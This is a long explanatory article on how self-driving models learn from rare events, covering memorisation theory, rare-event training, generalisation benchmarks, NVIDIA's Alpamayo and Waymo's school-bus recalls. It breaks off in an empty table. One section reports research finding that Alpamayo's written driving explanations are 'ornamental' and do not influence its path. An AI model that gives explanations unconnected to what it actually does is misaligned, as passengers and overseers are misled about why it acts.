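A fleet often has only one recording of an odd scene. Developers must then decide how closely the model should fit it, since a model that fits every oddity may be learning noise. Feldman argues that when the data has a long tail of rare cases, a model has to memorise such single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example if it gets the example right after training on it, but probably would not have if trained only on the rest of the data.

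Feldman considers data that fall into many groups, each with one right answer and a frequency that isn't known in advance. A group that appears once among n training examples may make up about 1/n of all cases, in which case it will probably come up again, or it may be so rare that it practically never will. One example can't show which. The best policy is to memorise the answer either way, because ignoring a useful answer causes errors whenever its group returns, while memorising one that is never needed again does no harm.

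Feldman's numerical illustration has 50,000 examples, 50,000 groups and ten possible answers. The groups follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their group. Even the best possible method gets about 15 per cent of new cases wrong, and the error rate is about 7 percentage points higher for a method that doesn't fit these single examples.

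The Good-Turing estimate explains the 15 per cent error rate. If 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their group, about 17 per cent of new cases will come from groups the model has never seen, and a guess among ten answers is wrong nine times out of ten. Memorising removes the avoidable 7 points of error but does not reduce the errors on these unseen groups.

The result depends on several assumptions. The model must be unable to work out the answer for many groups from the other groups, so the argument is weaker where a model generalises well. What the model learns from one example must also apply to the rest of that example's group. Finally, a fair share of the data must come from groups with a frequency near 1/n. If every group is much more common or much rarer than that, memorising single examples has almost no benefit.

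The recorded answer also has to be credible, and those from takeovers often aren't, because drivers react late or intervene needlessly. Feldman shows that memorising a single example still helps if its recorded answer is more likely to be right than any other, though it helps less as that margin narrows. If the model has many similar examples, they can reveal that an answer is wrong, and memorising it may do harm.

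Feldman reports some experimental support from later work with Chiyuan Zhang on standard image collections, in which removing the memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Driving is even further from these settings, since a car has to choose a path continuously instead of picking one answer from a list.

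Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, reduces accuracy most in the rarest groups of examples. This probably applies to driving too. If a developer shrinks a driving model to fit a car's computer, the model could get worse at one-off cases first, with little change in its average error.

### The curse of rarity

A rare event may have little effect on training even when a fleet has recorded it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this is the main difficulty and that it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution's tail. A single type of crash that happens once in a million trips would be enough to cause it.

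At each training step, the software calculates a change to the network's internal numbers from each example in a batch, then averages these changes. The average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the network should change. Most examples contain no information about rare dangers but still add noise to the average.

Let Y be the change that one example suggests for one internal number, and let μ be its average over all examples. Suppose that a share ρ of the examples is informative, and that the changes suggested by the others cancel out to zero on average. Now let Z equal Y for the informative examples and zero for the rest. Z has the same average, μ, so training on it pushes the network in the same direction. The noise, measured by the variance, is

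Var(Y) = E[Y²] − μ²

Var(Z) = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ × Var(Y)

where E means the average over all examples. The second line assumes that informative and ordinary examples suggest changes of about the same size. If one example in a million is informative, ignoring the rest cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million.

Suppose each ordinary example pushes the number up or down by 1 at random, while one example in a million is informative and always pushes it up by 1. If the software averages everything, it needs about a trillion examples before the informative push is as large as the noise, but it needs only about a million if it counts the ordinary examples as zero.

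As a car drives better, its dangerous moments become rarer and therefore harder to learn from. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, while in driving, safe moments often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one.

The assumptions are reasonable if the only goal is to reduce crashes and the network starts with random weights. They fit imitation learning less well, because ordinary driving teaches the model to keep its lane, so the contribution from ordinary driving is not zero. Once the model handles ordinary scenes well, the suggested changes from those scenes also tend to shrink, which leaves less noise to hide the rare ones. Liu and Feng say that the conditions need to hold only approximately, but a developer retraining a competent model on takeovers shouldn't expect a millionfold gain.

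Deciding which examples are informative is also hard. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2022, Liu and Feng warn against training on crashes alone, because without near misses the model can't learn what makes the difference between crashing and getting away safely. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, since nothing dangerous happens until another driver makes an unexpected move.

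### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car, rather than the car itself, to create dangerous situations efficiently. Their method removes the uneventful moments from each simulated drive and joins the critical ones, so the network learns only from those.

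In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and earned points whenever the car crashed. The method discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress.

Traffic that behaves so badly makes any car look dangerous, so the researchers correct the result with weights. If a situation x has probability P(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the test, each crash in that situation counts as

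P(x) / q(x)

of a crash. Suppose that a certain cut-in happens in one normal drive in 100,000 but in one test drive in 100. Each crash it causes then counts as a thousandth. If 10,000 test drives produce 30 such crashes, the corrected rate is 30 × 0.001 / 10,000, or three per million drives.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 300 of the 400-metre tests, compared with about one in six million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Measuring it to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times.

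They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and they estimate that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

These speed-ups are for measuring how safe a car is. Feng and colleagues left training the car on their near misses for later work. The weights also correct only for events the simulator can produce. It simulates vehicle manoeuvres on various road layouts, so the corrected crash rate is accurate for that traffic but excludes crashes involving parade floats or flooded roads. Generated scenes could widen the range, but somebody would have to estimate how often each occurs in reality.

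Developers can use the same weights to train a driving model. If they show it a rare scene 100 times as often as it occurs and count each showing as a hundredth, training targets the same average performance as before but uses less noisy data. Without the correction, the rare scene counts for more in training. Developers may want this when the scene is dangerous, but it can make ordinary driving worse. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes an uncorrected method that trains only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch. The resulting model handled rare events more safely but performed somewhat worse in common ones.

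Another approach avoids relying on rare examples for basic safety. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), which had already identified the noisy-gradient problem, divides the driving program into a part that learns and a fixed part that imposes hard safety limits. The limits apply from the first day, but engineers have to write them in advance, so they help in a new scene only if they still make sense there.

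### How much driving proves

The formula for unseen kinds also shows what can be concluded from a record with no failures. If a car fails at a rate of p per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, there is therefore 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

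Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

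Stronger claims need far more driving, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be lower, if it really is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

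The test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet only 5 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles to show that improvement in its death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before sale. At the time, Google's project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Today's fleets are much larger, and at 380,000 miles a day they cover 275 million miles in about two years. But developers retrain their models many times in two years, and strictly speaking each new version needs its own record. Miles driven by earlier versions are still relevant if little has changed, though a retrained model can lose skills as well as gain them.

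The rule of three is even less reassuring when a developer applies it to kinds of event the fleet has never met. After driving 100 million miles without meeting a parade float, a fleet can be fairly confident that it will meet parade floats less than once every 33 million miles. It could be just as confident about each of the 36,800 unseen kinds in the earlier example and still meet some event from this group every 2,700 miles.

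## Experiments on whether learned driving carries over to new situations

A fleet will keep meeting kinds of events it has never recorded, so it matters a lot how widely each lesson applies. Experiments can measure this, but the result depends on how the test scenes differ from the training data. The table shows four degrees of newness for a fleet that has already recorded the street cleaner.

| What is new | Example | What developers must keep out of training |
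|---|---|---|
| The recording | Another cleaner crosses the same street a week later | That recording |
| The place | A cleaner crosses a street in a city the fleet has never visited | Everything from that city |
| The combination | A cleaner crosses at a junction where the traffic lights have failed | Every recording that contains both |
| The kind of object or event | A parade float fills the street | Every recording of a parade |

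### What a held-out score measures

Developers usually test a model on recordings they held out of its training. If they pick these at random, almost every test scene closely resembles scenes in the training set, such as the same junction on another day. The score then measures how well the model handles new recordings of familiar scenes, and a model can do well by memorising what such scenes look like.

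Scores often fall when developers instead keep whole groups of scenes out of training, as they did for Adejumo and colleagues' trained monitor. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) holds out places, testing planners trained on North American and Singaporean data in 1,182 scenes from San Francisco and four German cities. The scenes include many pedestrians and cyclists.

New kinds of object or event are the hardest to test, because developers have to be sure that the training data contain nothing similar. They can't check this for a driving model built on a large language model. Its training data probably include photographs of elephants and parades, though they may not include examples of how to drive when an elephant is in the road.

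### Familiar and altered scenes in pairs

In April 2026, Katrin Renz and Andreas Geiger, self-driving researchers at the University of Tübingen, argued that most driving models are tested on the same scenarios they learned from, even when the exact data differ. Geiger warned in a post that "what looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization" (quoted in Landymore, *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*). The criticism applies to the usual tests in the CARLA simulator, including Bench2Drive. The gains that TakeAD and TakeVLA made on these tests after training on takeovers are therefore evidence of better driving in familiar kinds of scene on new routes.

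*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests learned driving on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator, about 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair contains a standard scene. The other keeps the same road, starting points and traffic but changes one thing. For example, a deer crosses instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an odd angle. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from that change.

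The tests covered seven driving models, each run three times. The table gives the percentage of routes each model completed successfully. The last column gives the fall relative to the model's own result on the familiar routes.

| Driving model | Main input | Familiar | Altered | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
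| Orion (uses a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | Exact object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The seven learned models' results fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The rule-based expert hardly got worse, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenes. Its result therefore shows that a car can solve these routes, but does not show whether hand-written rules generalise.

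PlanT 2.0's performance dropped the most, even though it receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. Perception errors therefore can't explain the whole problem. The two models built on language models had the smallest and second-largest drops, so general knowledge from pretraining doesn't reliably help.

### Which changes the models could handle

The average does not show the very large differences between kinds of change. For the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), Gerstenecker and colleagues compared scores that combine both successful completion and a driving score that deducts points for violations.

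| Change | Example | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmless appears | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4% |
| The reason to slow down looks different | An animal crosses the road | 7% |
| The obstacle to steer around looks different | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | 34% |
| The scene calls for an unfamiliar action | Lorries block the whole road | 54% |

The models' braking often carried over to new objects. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look a bit like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

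Whether a model steered around an obstacle often depended on a specific cue. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0, though the site still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 relied on the traffic cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 without them, even with the large warning sign still in place. Apparently, neither model had learned that it should change lanes because something was in the way.

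This kind of shortcut is reasonable for a network to learn from CARLA, where construction sites always look much the same. If every site in the training data has both a sign and cones, either one predicts the right manoeuvre perfectly. Learning which features matter would require a varied set of sites.

When lorries or hay bales blocked the entire road, the correct response was to stop and wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive on at full speed. All four models failed completely when the road was blocked by a wall, which in most cases had a picture of the road continuing painted or displayed on it. Even TransFuser++ hit the wall, although its lidar measures distances, which a picture doesn't affect.

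SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of cases where pedestrians walked along the lane in front of it. Its verbal descriptions of its own driving often referred to following a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had learned to describe and follow vehicles in that position, but not people on foot.

These models learned from a simulator with a small range of scenes and objects, so they probably did worse on the test than a commercial system would after years of varied real driving. The researchers limit their conclusions to simulation. But the results show that a model can score well on familiar scenes by relying on cues that have little to do with the reason for a manoeuvre. A developer can't rule this out by adding more test scenes of the same kind.

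### Waymo's difficult scenes and their human-rated score

Recordings of real driving aren't limited to CARLA's scenery. Xu and colleagues' collection of rare scenes from Waymo's logs contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories. Some cities appear only in the test set, so it includes new places as well as new recordings. But the test and training scenes fall into the same categories, and a single overall score doesn't show how well a model performs at each degree of newness.

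The test also needs a fair way to judge a path, because there may be several good ways around a falling scooter. At a critical moment in each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and grade them from 0 to 10. A path loses two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. The best of the three always gets at least 6.

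A model's path receives the grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond the permitted distance, the score falls quickly:

score = grade × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At about 40 kilometres per hour or more, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The permitted distance along the road is four times as large. If a model exceeds the limit by 20 per cent at both times, a grade of 10 falls to 6.3. If it exceeds the limit by about 40 per cent, the grade falls to 4, the lowest score the test gives.

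Xu and colleagues list six methods with published descriptions, which scored between 7.54 and 7.99 on the test set. Poutine, a driving model based on a language model, scored highest. A more recent method, described in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026), scored 7.96 on the validation scenes, just above the previous best published result of 7.91. On the test set it scored 7.74, below Poutine.

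An average score near 8 is hard to interpret. A model could get it by driving fairly well in every scene, or by matching a path graded 10 in two thirds of the scenes and getting the minimum of 4 in the rest, which would be much more dangerous.

The human grades seem to be a useful measure. The supplement to Xu and colleagues' paper compares them with automatic measures, such as collisions and progress, in simulations with reactive traffic, and the two agreed on the best path in 82 per cent of cases. Distance from the recorded path, the traditional measure, picked the best path in only 51 per cent. However, the leaderboard is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show how a model handles the consequences of its own plan.

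Training on rare scenes improved performance only slightly in one of Waymo's internal tests. A simple model based on Gemini, Google's language model, scored 7.14 at first and 7.22 after training on about two thousand recordings of difficult scenes. Adding more cameras helped about as much, raising the score to 7.30, and generating several paths instead of one raised it to 7.39.

The scores also don't show whether reasoning in words helps. Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA are all built on the language model Qwen2.5 and write out their reasoning before they plan a path. They scored 7.99, 7.74 and 7.56, while UniPlan, which doesn't use a language model, scored 7.78. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds that results vary more among models that use language. Part of Poutine's lead may come from its reinforcement learning, which rewarded the human-rated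 score itself, while AutoVLA's rewarded closeness to the recorded path.

### Models that give reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of open driving models designed to reason about rare scenes. Its language part receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. For the street cleaner, the explanation might be "slow down because a worker is stepping into the lane". A second network then produces the car's path.

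The second network learns by a method called flow matching, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. During training, the software mixes the human driver's action a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

During training, the network receives z, a mixture of the noise ε and the human's action a in proportions set by t, a random number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, the network starts from pure noise and moves step by step towards a path. At each step it can use the internal numbers that the language part computed from the images and the explanation.

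Many older collections of driving explanations are poor training material. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) cites one that advises caution without saying what the car should do. Other explanations name causes that had not yet happened when the car made its decision, because the person or program writing them had watched the whole video. For Alpamayo, annotators first mark the moment of decision, then choose the decision from a fixed list and name only causes visible by that moment.

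The list of causes is open-ended, so an annotator could write that a parade is blocking the street. The list of decisions includes yielding, changing lanes and pulling over, but not reversing. A model that learned only from these decisions could correctly describe a new kind of scene and still lack the right response.

Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, has 8.2 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in its language part and 2.3 billion in its path generator, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has a 32-billion-parameter language part and cameras covering all directions. NVIDIA released its weights on 4 August, according to the company's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super mainly as a teacher for smaller models that can run in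 a car.

The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, came out in November and has only 2 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model running on NVIDIA's in-car computer turns a camera image into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers less than three metres in that time.

To save time, Alpamayo 2 Edge writes explanations only when they are needed. This makes sense in routine traffic, but it depends on the model detecting which scenes are not routine. If the model classifies a strange scene as ordinary, it may skip the reasoning when it would be most useful.

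NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation improved this model's driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. That large gain measures the effect of practice in simulation. To find out how much the explanations help, researchers have to change or remove them and keep everything else the same.

### Do the reasons affect the driving?

*VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a way to replace an explanation in Alpamayo. The researchers keep the images the same, insert different text, and recompute the internal numbers as if the model had written it. As a check, they inserted the model's own text and got an identical path, so any change in the path must come from the new words.

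*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model contradictory explanations of the same scene, some calling for emergency braking and others for a turn or hard acceleration. The model produced almost the same path each time, as long as it had either the images or the car's recent movements. The explanations had no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5 in any version of the test. A second model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to them when the researchers removed the images.

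The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental" and concludes that the models produce it in parallel with the path. Alpamayo's design lets the path generator use the reasoning, so the cause is more likely the training. Training rewards the network for matching the human's path, and the images and recent movements usually contain enough information to do that. The reasoning describes the same scene, so using it would improve the match only slightly.

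This is particularly striking for Alpamayo 1.5 because NVIDIA gave it extra training to make its explanations match its driving. An explanation can match a path without influencing it, and a passenger who reads "slowing for a pedestrian" as the car slows down can't tell whether the explanation affected the driving.

One weakness of the test is that ignoring an instruction to accelerate towards a visible obstacle is good driving. A model that does so might still use sensible reasoning when the images are ambiguous. Learning to write explanations could also improve how the model represents a scene, even if the finished text has no effect. The result doesn't apply to every reasoning model. TakeVLA, for example, braked earlier after its developers trained it to write its warnings earlier.

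### What more data and larger models bring

Instead of adding explicit reasoning, developers can train on more driving and hope that the model generalises better. Several research groups have measured how performance changes with the amount of data. Errors often follow a power law:

error = c × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data and c and b are constants. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.2, for example, each doubling would cut it by about 13 per cent.

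*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found a close fit to this pattern when comparing planned paths with recorded ones. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the amount of data and error was −0.963. In closed-loop tests, however, adding more data eventually stopped improving the driving.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, a range of nine doublings. A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), summarises the results as a roughly equal gain from each doubling, on both open- and closed-loop measures. This is more encouraging, but the returns per hour diminish, because the first doubling required 16 extra hours and the last required 4,096.

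These curves describe average performance, which rare scenes barely affect. If difficult scenes make up 0.03 per cent of driving, 8,192 hours contain about two and a half hours of them. If a model could learn about such scenes only from similar examples, its performance in them would lag its performance in ordinary traffic by almost 12 doublings of training data. The gap should be smaller in practice, because the model can also learn things from ordinary driving that help in strange scenes, such as how pedestrians move.

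The available experiments suggest that driving in rare scenes improves more slowly when developers simply record more traffic. In the World Engine study, extra recordings of ordinary scenes even made the model slightly worse in difficult ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the 2024 scaling study as showing that adding rare scenes works better than adding randomly chosen ones. According to Tech Brew, the robotaxi company Motional told an audience in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the data its fleet collects is useful.

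The same 2024 study found that models with enough suitable data could handle new combinations of familiar elements. The failures at altered construction sites in CARLA seem to conflict with this finding, but they probably occurred because CARLA nearly always shows signs, cones and blocked lanes together, while real recordings show them in many different arrangements.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that results also improved as the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But a car has limited computing power, so the version NVIDIA built for use on the road is much smaller than its largest version.

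### Collecting cases or understanding them

Ed Olson argues against collecting edge cases partly because it is inefficient. In the Tech Brew interview, he estimates that learning by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that understood how people behave would need far less data. He expects odd-looking objects, such as a disco ball, to be easier to deal with than unusual human behaviour, since general-purpose vision programs already handle such objects fairly well.

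The CARLA experiments partly support this. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal worsened driving much less than requiring an unfamiliar action did. But odd-looking objects were still a serious problem when the car had to steer around them, even for PlanT 2.0, which had their exact positions. General vision programs provide the skill of recognising an object, but not the separate skill of knowing what to do about it.

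In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, quotes his own 2016 argument that machine learning works only to the extent that new situations resemble the training data. A person who knows little about parades can still think, "There're a lot of people, so let's stop and wait a while," but a car may have nothing in its data that leads it to do the same.

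The blocked-road test closely resembles Marcus's example. The right response was to wait, which the training scenes had never required, and none of the four strongest models did so reliably. This strongly supports his view of narrowly trained models. His essay also contains some evidence against a more general version of the argument. He wrote that snow and rain were less of a problem by 2023 than in 2016. Cars can therefore get much better at handling conditions that once counted as exceptional, even if there will always be other exceptions.

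Wayve, a London company that trains a single driving model for many cities and vehicles, argues that broad training already produces general skills. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that the key question is how to handle things a car has not seen before. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, he says that no known technology does this better than deep learning. On this view, a model trained on varied enough driving has to learn what roads and people have in common, because it can't memorise every street.

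Wayve's best evidence comes from driving in new places. The company says its British-trained model approached its UK performance in the United States after 500 hours of additional American driving, collected over eight weeks. It also reports a threefold improvement in Germany in "zero-shot" tests, which use no training data from the test location. By 2026, Wayve was claiming zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities, which a system that only memorised streets could not do.

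Many scenes in a new city also resemble those in other cities. Drivers in Hamburg and Leeds both stop for red lights and pass parked vans, so a car can drive well in hundreds of cities without facing a blocked road or a parade. The number of cities doesn't show how often a supervising driver had to take over, either. IoT Insider reports that Wayve's robotaxis in London still have a supervising driver on board.

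EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model passed more tests on new scenarios as its training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. This is evidence of transfer, but its strength depends on how the new scenarios differed from the old ones. New arrangements of cars at a junction would be a far easier test than a wall across the road.

Olson and Kendall both want a car that can handle scenes missing from its records, but they disagree about whether broad training is enough to produce one. The experiments give no reason to stop collecting rare cases, which appear to improve a model more than the same amount of ordinary driving. They also don't show that a model gains the understanding it lacks by writing out its reasoning, because what it writes may not affect the car's path.

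Researchers could test Wayve's argument more directly with paired scenes, by giving a model trained on varied driving from hundreds of cities the same altered construction sites, blocked roads and painted walls that the CARLA models failed on. If its performance fell by only a few per cent, narrow training would be the likely cause of the earlier failures. Training on more cities would probably not solve the problem if this model also drove into the wall.

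## What deployed fleets show about repeated and new failures

Public roads provide a rougher version of these paired tests. A company's cars fail in some situation, the company changes something, and the cars later meet the same situation. In the United States, much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually sends its cars new software, but it must also describe the defect, when it found out and what it changed. Waymo and Zoox didn't state in their reports whether engineers retrained a model or wrote a new rule, so the reports are better evidence of whether a correction lasted than of how the cars learned it.

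### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a driverless Waymo in Atlanta failed to stop for one on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

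A stopped school bus is a routine situation, not a wildcard. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. The cars were designed to stop for the buses and apparently did so most of the time.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the failure. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear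 the way. Waymo says this behaviour first appeared with that release.

By this account, the company caused the problem itself when a change to another part of the system stopped two functions from working together. Developers who retrain a model on takeovers have a similar worry, that the model will lose old skills, but these cars don't seem to have lost anything they had learned about school buses.

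In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that the violations had become more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the defect.

### Five violations after the fix

By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally, had alleged 19 violations by Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. Five of the 19 alleged violations happened after Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place.

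The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but would not suspend service, because it believed its earlier fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

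Some or all of the cars involved in the five violations may still have been running the old software. The rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, and the district had already listed all five violations in a memo dated 20 November. If the cars were running the old software, Waymo's assurance was premature, but the violations don't show whether the correction worked.

Later violations can't be explained this way. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any Atlanta case that happened before the August software release must have had a different cause. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue.

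Waymo also met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). School buses don't all have the same lights, so the company may have suspected that its cars were misreading some of them. That would be a failure to generalise from the buses in the training data to others, and collecting more examples would be a sensible response. But Waymo has described the meeting only in general terms, and it is unclear whether any recordings of Austin's buses went into training.

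### A car that stopped and asked

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, describes the facts so far in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was approaching a school bus that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

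The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

When it was unsure, this car did most of what developers would want. It stopped, asked the right question and waited. The person who answered made the error, so more recordings of school buses would not have prevented it. But the software also fell short, because nearly four months after the Atlanta incident it still needed help to interpret a school bus's signals in clear daylight, and it then acted on an answer that those signals contradicted.

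Two days later, another Waymo passed a school bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of these cases.

### What a majority after the fix means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA notes that most of the reported incidents took place after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

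The correction could have reduced the rate of violations even if a majority came after it, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while cars with the correction had been driving for almost a year. Suppose there were ten violations a month before the correction and four a month during seven months of school afterwards. That makes 20 before and 28 after, so 58 per cent came after the correction even though the monthly number fell by 60 per cent. A growing fleet would push the share up further.

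The most useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each car had, but the agency's summary of the new inquiry gives neither that number nor the total number of incidents. Without a rate per encounter, it is also hard to assess Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Peña said that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year, but people also drive past school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do.

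Still, a complete correction should have brought this failure close to zero, so the later incidents probably have other causes. A car may misread the lights, a remote assistant may give the wrong answer, or a car may never begin to stop, which the recalled defect doesn't cover. The school district counts all of these as the same violation, but they are separate faults, and correcting one doesn't fix the others. The lack of citations since March suggests that Waymo has dealt with several of them, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

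### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are another familiar hazard, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into them. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events reported in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
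|---|---|---|
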